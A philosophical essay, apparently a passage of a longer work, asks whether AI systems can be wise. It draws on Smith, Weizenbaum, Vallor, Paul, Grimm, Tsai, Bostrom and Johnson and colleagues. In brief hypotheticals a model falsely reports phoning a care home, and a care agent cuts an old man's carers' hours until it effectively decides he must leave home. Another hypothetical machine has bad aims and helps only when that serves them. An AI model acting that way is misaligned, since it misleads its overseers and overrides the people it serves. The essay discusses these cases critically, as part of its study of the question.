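Brian Cantwell Smith, a philosopher and computer scientist, thinks machines lack commitment. His book *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence: Reckoning and Judgment* (2019) distinguishes reckoning from judgment. Reckoning is the calculative rationality that computers excel at, and Smith includes modern systems that learn from data. Judgment is dispassionate thought grounded in ethical commitment and responsible action. Someone who judges can tell the world from their own picture of it, and cares whether the picture is right. Suppose Joan uses a model to look for a home, and it outputs that one two streets away has a free room. If the model has only produced a likely sentence, it has no stake in whether the home closed last year. Joan's cousin, who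 is fond of the old man, would call the home to check.

Checking may not require caring, however. Developers can train a system to look things up before it answers, and Joan would get the correct information whether or not the system cared. Smith could say that such a system still does not care whether her father is safe. He may well be right, but that need not affect the advice. Pamuk (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and the problem of judgment*, objects that Smith's standard is highly idealised and that its implications for the use of AI are unclear. People often fall short of it too, so Pamuk would want to know, for each kind of decision, how often people and machines go wrong and how bad the results are.

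Having a personal stake in a decision can also make judgement worse. People reasoned better about a friend's unfaithful partner than about their own, and Joan's exhaustion does not help her think. Smith can reply that the commitment he means is to getting the world right, not to a personal interest in the outcome. But then an adviser does not need a life of their own that depends on the decision, which makes the link between judgement and living a human life much weaker.

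### Weizenbaum on judgement and calculation

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, came to his doubts by writing a chatbot. His program ELIZA, from the mid-1960s, searched each typed sentence for keywords and usually turned it into a question, imitating a psychotherapist who lets the patient do most of the talking. He chose that role because such a therapist can pretend to know almost nothing about the world. According to *The Limits of Computation*, a paper on ELIZA and its successors, he was startled by how quickly and deeply people became emotionally involved with the program.

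Joseph Weizenbaum concluded in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) that computers' intelligence, however great, must always be "alien to genuine human problems and concerns" (quoted in Today in Science History's *Joseph Weizenbaum Quotes*). Human concerns grow out of having a human body and a human history, and a computer has neither. *Wisdom and Machines* (Angus, 1979), a review of the book, quotes his moral conclusion that people ought not to give computers tasks that demand wisdom, since nobody then knew how to make computers wise.

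Weizenbaum's claim about alien concerns applies to every future machine, but his moral rule would no longer apply if somebody found a way to make computers wise. He allowed that a computer might sometimes reach correct decisions in law or psychiatry, but "on bases no human being should be willing to accept". He worried that people would then have no grounds for challenging a machine's decisions. This is a serious objection to letting a machine decide whether Joan's father may stay at home, but a much weaker one to Joan asking a machine for suggestions, because she can look at the reasons and reject them.

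Angus admired the book but complained that Weizenbaum explains at length what is wrong with calculation and never gives a positive account of judgement. Without one, it is hard to say what a machine would have to do to show judgement. This is more of a problem now, because ELIZA contained no information about human concerns, whereas a current language model can generate text about Joan's guilt over her father before she has mentioned it.

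### Vallor's mirror

Shannon Vallor, a philosopher at the University of Edinburgh, explains this apparent insight by describing AI systems as "immense mirrors of human intelligence" that reflect people's recorded thoughts, judgements and desires. The phrase comes from her book *The AI Mirror*, as quoted in a review in Comment. On this view, an AI system can express worry without being worried.

Vallor (2024), in *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think*, criticizes the word "superhuman". At a 2023 conference, she asked Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher who warns about losing control of superhuman systems, how a system without conscious self-reflection, empathy or moral intelligence could become superhuman merely by solving problems faster. She thinks calling AI superhuman encourages people to undervalue their own agency and to forget the difference between a mind and a tool.

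Vallor is right that beating people at many tasks does not make a machine more than human. The term "superhuman wisdom" needs the same care, because a machine might give better advice than people do and yet have no life to live wisely. But her point about the word "superhuman" doesn't settle how good the advice is. She also groups together qualities that could exist separately. A system without consciousness might still judge moral cases well, and one would have to test its judgements to find out.

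### Engagement with the world

Peschl, Wagenender and colleagues (2025) give the broadest version of this argument in *Can we Expect AI to be Wise?*. They draw on theories in cognitive science that treat thinking as something a living body does together with its surroundings, and on the sociologist Hartmut Rosa's idea of "resonance", a relationship in which a person and the world respond to each other and both change. They argue that a language model has access to the world only through documents that people made, so any meaning in its output is "borrowed". In their view, it applies categories it already has, and encounters cannot transform it. They also think it is unsuited to a future that does not resemble the past, because it extends past patterns.

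The survey by Peschl and colleagues adds little support. Of 191 respondents, 144 finished a questionnaire that defined resonance and asked them to complete the sentence "I perceive resonance...". They wrote about nature, personal growth, emotions, belonging and conversation. Peschl and colleagues conclude that resonance is closely linked to wisdom, but the questions they describe are about resonance and spirituality, so the answers cannot establish that link. Their point about the future is also weaker than it sounds, since people too can learn only from the past.

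The claim about transformation is stronger. A counsellor who gives a family bad advice and later hears how it ended may never give that advice again. The numbers inside a language model normally stay fixed while people use it, so advising Joan badly does not change it unless a developer later trains it on what happened. This difference is real, but it looks more like a result of how companies currently build these systems than of their having no life.

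### Advice on grief from someone who has never lost anyone

Suppose Joan's father dies in the spring. Two months later she still reaches for the phone on Sunday evenings to ring him. She feels relief as well as sorrow and is ashamed of the relief. Her brother wants to sell the house at once, and her manager keeps asking when she will be back full time.

Suppose Joan is grieving and deciding whether to sell her house. She could ask her neighbour Tom, whose wife died a few years ago, or Ruth, a thirty-year-old bereavement counsellor who has listened to several hundred mourners but has never lost anyone close. If understanding came only from living through something, Tom should be the better adviser. Perhaps he is, but he might tell Joan to sell because selling his own house did him good. Ruth knows that relief is common after a long decline, that some people regret a quick sale while others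 regret waiting, and which questions help to tell them apart. Joan may still prefer to talk to Tom because he has been through it, and his company would be worth having, but that doesn't make his advice wiser. If Ruth's advice is at least as wise as Tom's, then the premise that wisdom requires first-hand experience is false in its simplest form.

Defenders of the premise can weaken it to say that an adviser must have lived *some* human life. This is much more plausible, and Ruth is not a counterexample to it. She has been homesick, has ended a relationship and has lain awake afraid that her mother might die, and she can use those experiences to understand ones she hasn't had. But no other human adviser could be a counterexample either. Everyone who has ever given wise advice has lived a human life, so their example cannot show whether such a life is necessary for wisdom or just something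 they all happened to have.

Suppose Joan asks a language model trained on a vast number of accounts of bereavement, including memoirs, letters, clinical handbooks and forum posts. It can draw on far more cases than Ruth and is less likely than Tom to generalise from one. But the accounts are not a fair sample, because people who recover quietly probably write less about it and convention shapes what others write. Ruth also sees some of her clients again after a year, while a written account doesn't show what happened after its writer stopped. And the model has no losses of its own to reason from, not even small ones.

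### What descriptions leave out

The American philosopher L. A. Paul has done the best-known work on what someone who lacks certain experiences, as a model does, might be missing. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), she argues that people can learn what some things are like, such as tasting a durian, only by experiencing them. Some experiences also change what a person wants. Having a first child often does both, and losing a parent may too.

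Paul's main concern is with choice. A standard way to choose between options is to calculate the expected value of each:

expected value = Σ (probability of an outcome × its value to the person choosing), summed over the possible outcomes

Someone deciding whether to have a child can estimate some of the probabilities from other people's lives. Paul argues that it is harder to judge how much each outcome is worth to that person, because this depends on what parenthood will be like for them, which they cannot know yet, and becoming a parent may change what they value. She compares the choice to being offered the chance to become a vampire. All your friends who have done it recommend it, but they are vampires now, and it is unclear how much weight a human should give their enthusiasm.

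If Paul is right, the model lacks Tom's knowledge of what losing someone is like. But Tom knows only what it was like for him. He cannot fill in the values for Joan, and Paul doubts that other people's reports can do it either. Human advisers therefore have a gap too, and the machine is less far behind them than it would have to be for the argument to work. An adviser can also give good advice without having experienced grief. If Joan's brother is certain that he will feel better once the house is gone, for example, the adviser can point out that he can't know that yet.

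The philosopher Elizabeth Harman replied to Paul that testimony can be enough. You may learn from others that an experience would be good for you without learning what it is like. Someone blind from birth does not know what red looks like, but can learn that a red tie might upset people at a funeral and advise a friend not to wear one. An adviser who has no idea how bad grief feels might still give it too little weight against a promotion. But mourners show a good deal about how much grief matters by what they do. They turn down jobs, stop eating and drive two hours to sit in an empty house, and other people write about it.

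### Testimony, fiction and understanding

People learn much of what they know about life from testimony, or what others tell them. Tolstoy had not died when he wrote *The Death of Ivan Ilyich*, yet readers learn from it how lonely a dying man can be when everyone around him pretends he will recover. Peschl and colleagues begin their survey of wisdom traditions with ancient Egypt, where an ageing father passed on his wisdom by instructing his son. But both the son and Tolstoy's readers had lives of their own to connect this testimony with.

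Another reply is that experience may be the usual cause of wisdom without being part of it. People usually become strong by exercising, but someone who got the same muscles from a drug would be just as strong. No drug could make someone a veteran, however, because having served is part of what the word means. Monika Ardelt treats wisdom more like being a veteran. Pope Leo's encyclical, which Noema's *AI's Greatest Gift To Humanity* quotes, describes language models as lacking the "affective, relational and spiritual perspective" through which people grow in wisdom. That claim is about how people become wise, and leaves open whether something else could become wise differently.

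Donald Davidson's 1987 thought experiment helps separate the two views. Lightning strikes a swamp and by chance assembles an exact copy of a man. Suppose the man is wise. The copy has no past, but it gives the same advice he would. If wisdom is like strength, the copy is wise. Davidson himself denied that its words would mean anything, because it had never learned them through contact with the things they name. Even so, Joan would do just as well to follow its advice. The strength view therefore seems right for advice, while the veteran view is more persuasive on whether the adviser itself is wise. The experience premise does not rule out another route to wisdom, though the thought experiment doesn't show that machines have found one.

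Shane Ryan prefers understanding to knowledge because testimony alone does not equip someone to advise others, and the same reason serves as a counter-reply here. Suppose a friend of Joan's has heard from a reliable source that people should not sell a parent's house in the first year. If the advice is sound, the friend knows something true and useful. But she may not know why it is sound, or that it no longer applies if Joan cannot pay the bills or dreads going in because she found her father on the stairs. Someone who understands the advice grasps how it depends on its reasons, and so can tell what to do when the case changes.

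This is a good objection to relying on a single piece of testimony, but it is less convincing against a large body of testimony. Historians of the French Revolution know it only through the documents and objects that others left behind, yet the best of them understand it better than most people who were there. They compare accounts, notice who had reason to lie and work out what would have happened otherwise. Some philosophers go further and hold that understanding is a kind of knowing, in which case enough of the right knowledge would amount to understanding. But historians know from their own lives what fear and ambition are, so their example doesn't settle whether a machine could do the same.

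One could test whether a model understands Joan's case by changing the details and checking whether its advice changes as it should. Writing in Noema about GPT-3, a language model from 2020, Vallor described understanding as what lets an agent make new connections that hold up under its values and goals. If that is right, a model without understanding should struggle with unfamiliar cases, so handling them well would be evidence that it understands. GPT-3's failures are weak evidence about later models.

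Peschl and colleagues would not accept such evidence, because they think language models manipulate symbols without grasping any meaning. They cite John Searle's 1980 argument, in which a man who knows no Chinese produces perfect replies in Chinese by following rules for matching symbols. But if replies can be just as good without understanding, wise advice does not require it. If understanding does make a difference to the advice, tests can look for that difference.

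### What each version threatens

The versions do not all count against machine wisdom in the same sense. They also differ in how much they depend on whether machines have experiences, meaning that there is something it is like to be a machine.

| Version | What it requires | What it mainly threatens | Does it matter whether machines have experiences? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aristotle and Hursthouse | Familiarity with many particular cases | Wise advice and wise agency | Little, since a machine could store and compare cases without feeling anything |
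| Dreyfus | A body and emotional involvement while learning | Wise agency, where quick skilled responses matter most | For the emotion, yes, but not for the body |
| Smith | Caring whether one is right about the world | Wise agency | Yes, if caring requires feeling |
| Weizenbaum | Human concerns, and grounds people can accept | Wise agency, especially where a machine makes the decision | Little, since a machine with feelings could still have alien concerns |
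| Peschl and colleagues | A bodily relationship with the world that changes both sides | Wise agency and living wisely | Partly, since they also require a living body |
| Paul | Knowing what an experience is like | Some advice about life-changing choices | Yes, and they would have to be the right experiences |

The case for requiring a human life is weaker for wise advice than for wise agency. A model's advice depends partly on the cases it knows and the details it can perceive, and developers can improve both without giving it a life. But an agent that looks after Joan's father for months has to notice things nobody has described to it, and it has to keep checking its picture of him against how he actually is. Smith's worry is most pressing for this kind of work, even if a machine could do the checking without caring.

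The premise that no machine lives a human life is true in the ordinary sense. No machine has had a childhood or buried a father, and that would still be true if machines turned out to have experiences. But it is hard to explain why wisdom would require a life that is human in every respect. An intelligent alien who had loved and lost others of its kind might give Joan excellent advice about grief. If wisdom requires only some life of one's own, with attachments and losses, then the argument needs the stronger premise that machines have no experiences at all.

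Vallor writes that an AI tool is "dark inside", and Noema quotes Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, as writing that AI mimics the structure of human inner life without having any. They may be right, but researchers have no agreed test that would settle the matter. A model's own statements about whether it has feelings are nearly worthless as evidence either way, because it learned to talk about feelings from people who had them. Critics who base their argument on the absence of experience are therefore assuming something nobody has established.

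Whether a machine could live wisely depends most heavily on what makes a life go well. If only pleasure and the absence of pain do, a machine that feels nothing has no life to live well or badly, however good its advice. If fulfilling desires is what matters, a machine with lasting aims might have a life in some thin sense even without feelings. But that life would not be a human one, and managing it well might require very little of what a person needs to know.

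## Whether a machine must have good aims of its own to be wise

Someone can understand what makes human lives go well without trying to improve anyone's life. A con man may understand a widow's loneliness better than her children do. Aristotle thought such a man could not have practical wisdom, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes his conclusion that "it is impossible to be practically wise without being good". He reasoned that only good people see clearly which ends are worth pursuing. Wickedness distorts this judgment, so a wicked person starts deliberating with a mistaken idea of what to pursue, and cleverness only helps him act on it.

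Most people seem to use the word "wise" in a similar way. Grimm cites a survey in which North American students and adults named intelligent people and wise people. For intelligence they mostly named scientists, politicians and inventors, such as Einstein and Bill Gates. For wisdom they named moral and spiritual leaders, such as Gandhi and Mother Teresa. Only Oprah Winfrey appeared on both lists. But people who named admirable examples may still think that an unpleasant person can be wise.

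### The devil and the depressed sage

Whitcomb thinks that practical wisdom is knowing how to live well and that someone can have this knowledge without using it. One of his two main examples is Mephistopheles, the devil to whom Faust sells his soul. Mephistopheles knows which advice will ruin Faust's life and gives it to him, so he presumably also knows which advice would make it go well. He is wicked but doesn't seem to be a fool. Whitcomb adds that, according to legend, the devil was once an angel. If the angel was wise and fell because his desires changed, not because he forgot anything, it seems odd to say he lost his wisdom.

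Grimm replies that people can give bad advice without knowing what good advice would be, just as a hopeless poker player can teach others to play badly. That describes a careless adviser better than it describes Mephistopheles, who would need to recognise good options to keep steering Faust away from a good life.

Grimm's other reply is better. He calls Mephistopheles "wise in the ways of men", meaning that the devil understands people's fears and vanities and can exploit them. But the devil wrongly thinks it better to rule in Hell than to serve in Heaven, so he lacks knowledge of what matters, which is part of what wisdom requires. Whitcomb could respond by imagining a devil who knows perfectly well that serving would be the better life but is too proud to choose it. Grimm would then need to show that nobody can really know which life is better and still not choose it.

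Whitcomb's other example is a wise man who takes a drug that cures a fatal illness but leaves him deeply depressed. He now wants only to sit alone in a dark room. He still knows everything he knew about living, and he gives visitors good advice if they prod him. Whitcomb doesn't think the man has lost his wisdom.

Grimm points out that this man still acts on his knowledge when he advises people, because wise people care about others' well-being as well as their own. If he could easily help his visitors and refused, he would seem less wise. Sharon Ryan adds that a wise person with depression would try to get treatment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that someone who knows how to live well and refuses to try is deeply irrational, which seems incompatible with wisdom.

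The standard in Ryan's reply is too high for people who are ill. Depression often takes away the energy to make an appointment, and a man who can't bring himself to ring his doctor hasn't forgotten how to live. Whitcomb's example therefore seems sound for someone who can't act on what he knows, but it is less convincing for someone who is able to and doesn't bother.

A machine with no aims of its own would be something like the depressed sage. If Joan asks it about her father and gets a good answer, its lack of any wish for a good life doesn't harm her. A machine with bad aims would be more like Mephistopheles, and the more it knew about people, the more harm its advice could do. So an adviser doesn't seem to need good aims to give wise advice, but no bad aim can shape that advice.

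Whitcomb accepts that wise people are rarely wicked, and the only exceptions he can think of are Mephistopheles and perhaps Machiavelli. He explains that people who know how to live well will probably do so, just as people who know how to walk well seldom walk badly on purpose. This explanation depends on people wanting their own lives to go well, as nearly all do. A machine could know how humans live well without wanting its own life to go well, so the fact that wise people are rarely wicked is no reason to expect knowledgeable machines to be good.

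### Whether knowledge shows in conduct

Some philosophers doubt that a person can know what matters and not act on it. Grimm quotes Kierkegaard on a churchgoer who claims to understand completely how Christ lived poor and despised, while taking great care to be comfortable and respected himself. Kierkegaard concludes that the man has not understood. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel gives the modern example of Juliet, a white professor who argues sincerely that all races are equally intelligent. Yet her black students never look bright to her, and she needs more evidence to be convinced that a black job applicant is able. Schwitzgebel says that Juliet judges the races to be equal but doesn't believe it, because belief has to guide how a person acts.

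Grimm is inclined to think that the right kind of knowledge already brings good conduct, so good conduct need not be a separate condition for wisdom. Knowledge requires belief, and on this view a man who says his family matters most but never goes home doesn't believe it, so he doesn't know it. Grimm does not insist on this, and Whitcomb's example of a sage forced into heroin addiction is a difficult case for him. It is hard to believe that the sage stops knowing how to live as soon as he becomes addicted.

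Like Juliet, a language model can make good statements and still act poorly. Suppose a model tells Joan that her father's Sunday visitors matter more than a tidy budget. She then gives it control of his money and asks it to cut spending, and it cancels the taxi that brings them. On Grimm's stricter view, the model never knew that the visits mattered, while on Whitcomb's it may have known and failed to use the knowledge. Either way, the advice was good, but it was not enough reason for Joan to trust the model with the budget.

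### Grimm's and Tsai's conditions

Grimm requires a wise person to know what is good for well-being, where they stand in relation to it, and how to get it. Tsai sets similar conditions but adds that a wise person succeeds at living well in light of what they know. These conditions describe a person's own life, so they need some adjustment to apply to a machine that works on someone else's life.

| Condition | A machine that advises Joan | A machine that runs her father's care |
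|---|---|---|
| Knowing what matters | Weighs his dread of the home against the risk of another fall | Treats a missed meal as more urgent than a missed savings target |
| Knowing where one stands | Notices what Joan's account may have left out | Knows how he is today and which of its records are out of date |
| Having a strategy | Suggests steps that Joan could actually take | Finds another carer when one cancels at seven in the morning |
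| Succeeding at living well | Not needed for good advice | Needed only if the machine must live wisely as well as act wisely |

Grimm's first condition leaves open whose well-being counts, but he thinks the concept of wisdom is centred on humans. Someone who knew only what was good for daffodils or snails would not be wise in general. A machine that knew only how to make its own existence go well would not be wise in Grimm's sense, even if it succeeded. He also thinks the idea of a wise person concerned only with themselves is close to a contradiction. A machine could have the opposite shortcoming if it knew a great deal about human well-being but had no well-being of its own.

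His second condition is stricter than it looks. Grimm imagines a Confucius who unknowingly lives in a computer simulation. This Confucius knows that friendship is good, but his supposed friends are strings of code. Grimm thinks he falls short of wisdom because he is so badly wrong about his own situation. A machine could make a smaller mistake of the same kind by reporting that it had telephoned the care home when it had not. Developers can at least test for this by comparing the report with a log of what the system did.

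Tsai's condition is the hardest for a machine to meet. He thinks well-being consists in or comes from the overall success of a person's attitudes, meaning roughly that their goals are reached, their desires fulfilled and their beliefs true. Under this theory, a machine with lasting goals might have a little well-being even if it felt nothing.

The possibility of bad luck is a good reason to reject Tsai's condition for people too. Whitcomb imagines a person whose wise choices always end in tragedy through no fault of their own. Sharon Ryan and Shane Ryan therefore require only that a wise person be committed or disposed to living well. Grimm avoids some of the problem by separating complete wisdom, which almost nobody has, from the wisdom of people who are on the way to it, whom the Stoic philosopher Seneca called "progressors". A machine should not have to be completely wise to match human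 wisdom, because the humans it would be compared with are progressors at best.

### Tsai's defence of artificial wisdom

A more general objection is that wise people decide what to aim at, whereas machines only pursue the aims they have been given. In *Artificial wisdom: a philosophical framework* (2020), Tsai reconstructs the argument roughly as follows:

1. An agent is wise only if it can deliberate about the final goal of the domain it works in.
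2. An intelligent machine cannot deliberate about that goal.
3. So an intelligent machine cannot be wise.

The second premise fits the way engineers often describe intelligent machines. In Legg and Hutter's formula, for instance, the reward comes from outside the agent, which only has to find a way to collect it.

Tsai nevertheless thinks artificial wisdom is possible. In defending the skill account of wisdom, he argues that experts can and should deliberate about the ends of their skill, which suggests an answer to the second premise. A doctor aims at health, but she has to decide what health means for a man of ninety who would rather be in some pain than be drowsy all day. Philosophers call this specification, which means making a vague end definite enough to act on. A machine told to look after Joan's father would have to do this constantly, because its instructions don't settle whether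 his evening whisky is a harm or something worth protecting. Language models can already weigh such questions in writing, so the premise looks false for this kind of deliberation.

Whether a machine needs good aims of its own is harder to answer when it must decide whether to have an aim at all. A good carer might realise that an old man's family wants him quiet rather than well, and refuse to go along with it. Developers already train models to refuse some requests, so a machine can reject a user's aim, but it may do so only because training gave it another aim that takes priority. But people get their first aims from biology and upbringing, and usually question one aim by appealing to another. If that counts as deliberating about aims in a person, it is hard to see why it would not in a machine.

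A machine that can revise its aims could revise them for the worse, so Tsai also requires a wise machine to have a correct conception of well-being or of which goals are worthwhile.

Spence (2023) asks in *Smart Machines and Wise Guys* whether people and machines could share wisdom, as the philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek thinks they share moral agency. Verbeek's example is the ultrasound scan, which gives expectant parents information about the foetus and so creates decisions that earlier parents never faced. The scanner influences what the parents do, but it has no view about what they should do. Calling this shared agency could make the machine sound more like a moral adviser than it is.

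### Wisdom in the people around the machine

*Engineered wisdom for learning machines* (Karlan and Allen, 2022) is mainly about making the people who use and build machines wiser. It begins with a fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. A self-driving Uber test car approached a woman crossing the road with her bicycle, and its software tried several times to classify her but never identified her as a pedestrian. The employee behind the wheel, who was there to take over if necessary, had mostly been looking at her phone and saw the woman too late.

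Karlan and Allen define practical wisdom as a combination of knowledge, understanding and skill that helps someone find the truth and make better decisions in some domain. Its two main parts are breadth and an awareness of one's own limits and those of the situation. They take no position on whether wisdom requires moral goodness, though they think anyone making important decisions with AI should learn about the ethical issues. For example, a wise loan officer knows that an algorithm may discriminate against minority applicants and reviews the decision when it rejects one.

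Karlan and Allen want designers and programmers to be wise as well. In 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that learned from its conversations on Twitter, and withdrew it within a day because it had begun posting racist and sexist messages. Anyone who knew Twitter could have predicted that. Karlan and Allen also fault Uber's designers for not planning for how bored and complacent people become after watching a car drive itself safely for hours.

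This approach lets people supply the good aims, so the machine needs none of its own. It is sensible when a person reviews each important decision, as the loan officer does. But Uber also relied on a person to supply what the machine lacked, and she was not paying attention. If a machine made hundreds of small decisions a week about Joan's father, Joan would soon stop checking them, and what the machine tended to do on its own would matter a great deal.

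*Artificial Wisdom, AGI, and Consciousness* (Chella, 2025), a commentary on McGregor's framework, *The Philosophy of Artificial Wisdom*, discusses how artificial wisdom relates to consciousness and to artificial general intelligence (AGI). According to a summary by the company OwnYourAI, McGregor's framework distinguishes artificial wisdom from AGI. The summary also reports that researchers often use "artificial phronesis" for moral decision-making, particularly by robots. "Artificial wisdom" also covers careers, health and social policy, where some conflicts of values are not moral ones.

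Again according to that summary, the commentary treats access consciousness as more useful to engineers than questions about sentience. Information is access-conscious when a system can use it in reasoning and report it, whether or not the system feels anything. Access consciousness could help a machine trace its reasons and state how confident it is. If that is right, engineers could build important parts of wisdom without first settling whether machines have feelings. They would still have to give the machine good aims, because a system can have access to its reasons and still have bad aims, as a swindler does.

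### The orthogonality thesis

The philosopher Nick Bostrom has argued that good aims will not automatically come with greater intelligence. His orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with more or less any final goal. One of his examples is a superintelligent machine whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay.

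Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. The sand counter might learn chemistry, finance and human psychology, because each could help it count. It could predict exactly how miserable the islanders would be if it cleared them off the beach. But it would treat their misery as a reason not to clear them off only if that misery interfered with the counting.

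If wisdom includes good aims, and any level of intelligence can occur without them, then no level of intelligence guarantees wisdom. *Architectural Wisdom* relies on this argument. An agent without good aims could still give wise advice. The sand counter may know what would be best for Joan's father, and may tell her if being helpful gets it closer to the beach.

The orthogonality thesis is also about what is possible, not what is likely. Developers don't choose goals at random, and they train models on human writing, much of which is about what people owe each other. Experiments are needed to find out whether such training produces good aims or only convincing talk about them.

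Some moral realists reject the orthogonality thesis. Moral realists think there are moral facts that don't depend on anyone's opinion, and one might expect a sufficiently intelligent machine to discover them as it would mathematical facts. But to conclude that the machine would behave well, realists must also claim that knowing a moral fact motivates whoever knows it. Realists who deny this can accept orthogonality. They can say that the machine would know that clearing the beach was wrong and do it anyway, which would make it like Whitcomb's Mephistopheles.

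Realists who think that reason itself can motivate people have a stronger reply. The British philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pain like anyone else, unless it will fall on a Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday. He isn't mistaken about what the pain will be like, yet his preference seems irrational. If some aims are irrational in themselves, perhaps a superior mind would see this and drop them.

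Bostrom can answer that he is talking about intelligence, not full rationality. Parfit's man, for example, might be extremely good at getting his operations scheduled for Tuesdays. A realist could define intelligence to include responding to good reasons, which would make the orthogonality thesis false by definition. But then nobody could assume that the machines companies are building are intelligent in that sense. Skill at planning and prediction is easier to measure and sell, so companies have more reason to produce it.

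Grimm's account of wisdom assumes that there are facts about what is good for people, which is a problem for those who reject moral realism. He suspects that philosophers lose interest in wisdom when they doubt such facts. If there are none, "good aims" may just mean aims that some group endorses, and developers would have to choose the group.

### Who should decide

Even if a machine had excellent judgement and good aims, it would not follow that people should let it decide. Bostrom has proposed that people should defer to a superintelligence's opinion wherever feasible, because its beliefs would be more likely to be true. That is a reasonable rule about what to believe, but the right to decide depends on other things. The philosopher David Estlund uses the term "expert/boss fallacy" for the mistake of thinking that knowing better entitles someone to be in charge.

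Joan's father knows much less than his doctor about salt and blood pressure, but he is still entitled to eat bacon for breakfast because it's his body. A court may let someone else decide for him if he can no longer understand his choices, but not merely because someone wiser is available. Similarly, a machine wiser than every adult would not make adults incapable of running their own lives.

There are also practical reasons for caution about handing decisions to machines. People can question a human official, appeal against the official's decisions and vote out whoever made the appointment, and they would need similar checks on a machine. They would also have to tell a wise machine from a clever one with bad aims, which could be very difficult if both gave excellent advice before they had power. And if Aristotle is right that people learn judgement by exercising it, those who hand over their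 decisions may become less able to notice when the machine gets one wrong.

Much also depends on whether a machine completes a task for people or governs them. A self-driving car makes life-critical decisions, but the passenger chooses where to go and the law sets the rules of the road. A machine that looks after Joan's father is harder to classify. Choosing which carer comes on Thursday is a task, but deciding that he can no longer live at home is much closer to governing him. Yet a machine could effectively make that decision through a series of small tasks, by cutting his carers' hours a little each month until he could no longer manage at home.

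## Whether current training can produce wise judgement

A machine with good aims would still need good judgement to look after Joan's father well. Developers would have to train that judgement into it, and the methods that make a model excellent at mathematics may not make it wise. Johnson and colleagues, who explain wisdom as a way of coping with intractable problems, describe what a model would have to learn.

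### Strategies and the choice between them

On their account, people cope with such problems with strategies at two levels. Object-level strategies produce a possible answer. Many are heuristics, or rules of thumb, such as putting family relationships first or avoiding the worst case. Other strategies include imagining how a situation might unfold, or calculating a score, as doctors do to estimate a patient's risk. Heuristics use very little information, which can be an advantage in an unfamiliar situation, because an analysis that fits every detail of past cases may mistake coincidences for patterns.

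These strategies often conflict. "Look before you leap" and "he who hesitates is lost" are each good advice in some situations. Joan will choose the home if she puts safety first, but not if she puts her father's wishes first. So, in this account, she also needs metacognition to seek the information a strategy requires, settle conflicts between strategies, and check whether the resulting answer makes sense. Johnson and colleagues imagine a mother, Willa, who urges her quarrelling children to compromise over money for the sake of their relationship. She would question her usual advice if one child were taking advantage of the other.

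Their fullest example is Daphne, a world-class cardiologist with a patient whose symptoms she doesn't understand. She recognises that her usual methods don't fit the case, which takes intellectual humility that another cardiologist with the same medical knowledge might lack. A junior colleague knows more about the patient's history, so she asks him what he thinks. Her rule of thumb to trust her own judgement now conflicts with her rule to trust people who know more. She considers whether something unusual about this patient makes her colleague's expertise less relevant, decides that it doesn't, and adopts his view.

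Johnson and colleagues think this kind of metacognition is the weak point of current AI. Language models can sort mathematics problems by the method that solves them and, on easier problems, judge whether a step was right. But they often make up an answer instead of indicating that they don't have one, and they misjudge the strength of their evidence. Most of the studies behind these criticisms date from 2024 and 2025, so they cover models that developers have since replaced.

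### Imitating a wise decision

Training usually rewards a model for what it produces, regardless of the process. Suppose a developer collects thousands of cases like Daphne's and rewards a model whenever its decision matches hers. The model might learn to work out who knows more about the patient. It might instead learn the much cruder pattern that senior doctors in these examples usually consult a colleague, and recommend a consultation every time. Both approaches would score well on ordinary cases, but they would lead to different decisions when the colleague is confidently wrong, or when the patient will die in the ten minutes the conversation takes.

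Johnson and colleagues conclude that a system trained in this way would often copy a wise person's decisions without having the metacognition behind them. It is hard to tell from inspecting a network which strategy it has learned, so good scores don't show whether it has that metacognition.

This risk is real, but it doesn't mean that rewarding outputs must fail. If the training cases are varied enough, the crude rule scores worse, and the model does best by learning the real strategy. The argument also matters less for advice, which can be wise however a model produces it, than for agency. But people need wisdom most in unusual cases, where imitation is least reliable, and an agent running her father's care would meet such cases with nobody there to notice its mistakes.

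Johnson and colleagues also suspect that people evolved their basic metacognitive abilities and learn mainly object-level strategies from experience. If so, more experience might not give a machine metacognition, just as no amount of conversation will teach a squirrel to talk. But the comparison is loose, because a squirrel starts with a brain that evolution has already shaped, whereas a network starts with random numbers and gets nearly all its abilities from training. Training therefore partly substitutes for evolution as well as for upbringing.

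### Proposals for training, design and testing

One of their proposals is to train a model first to identify which strategy a case calls for, such as being humble, and then to carry that strategy out. Another is to have the model state its strategy along with its answer, and to reward it only if both are right. A model that recommended consulting Daphne's colleague because junior doctors need encouragement would get no reward.

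The strategy a model states may not be the one that produced its answer. Johnson and colleagues themselves cite evidence that models' explanations are often unfaithful to their underlying reasoning. Rewarding good explanations could therefore improve the explanations without changing the decisions. Some psychologists think that much of what people report about their own reasons is also a story they work out afterwards.

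Training may also not be enough if the design of the models is at fault. While a language model generates each fragment of text, no signals pass from later layers of the network back to earlier ones. Johnson and colleagues think this may explain why models struggle to reflect on their own thinking. The objection has less force against a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, because everything it has written becomes input for the next step, and it can correct an earlier mistake. They also suggest several changes to the design, which they describe as speculative:

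| Proposal | How it would work | What it might do for Joan |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoints | The system pauses when its confidence falls below a set level, then tries again or looks for outside confirmation | It checks a home's current fees instead of guessing them |
| Source ratings | The system gives less weight to sources that have often led it into error | An inspector's report counts for more than the home's brochure |
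| An auditor | A separate component looks for contradictions and neglected constraints | It rejects a plan that would use up her father's savings in a year |
| Debate | Independently trained models cross-examine an answer before the user gets it | One of them argues for letting him stay in his kitchen |

The checkpoints and source ratings seem most useful where someone can establish the facts. An auditor or a debate would also help with conflicts of values, but only if some part of the system could already recognise the better judgement.

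To test the result, Johnson and colleagues would start with the dilemmas psychologists use to measure wise reasoning in people. They would write new, more detailed versions, so that a model could not rely on answers it had seen in training, and have raters score the reasoning as well as the decision. They would add problems an AI agent might face itself, such as whether to carry out an ethically questionable request. They accept that no test can replace experience of the system in use, so they want people to introduce such systems slowly.

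### The feedback problem

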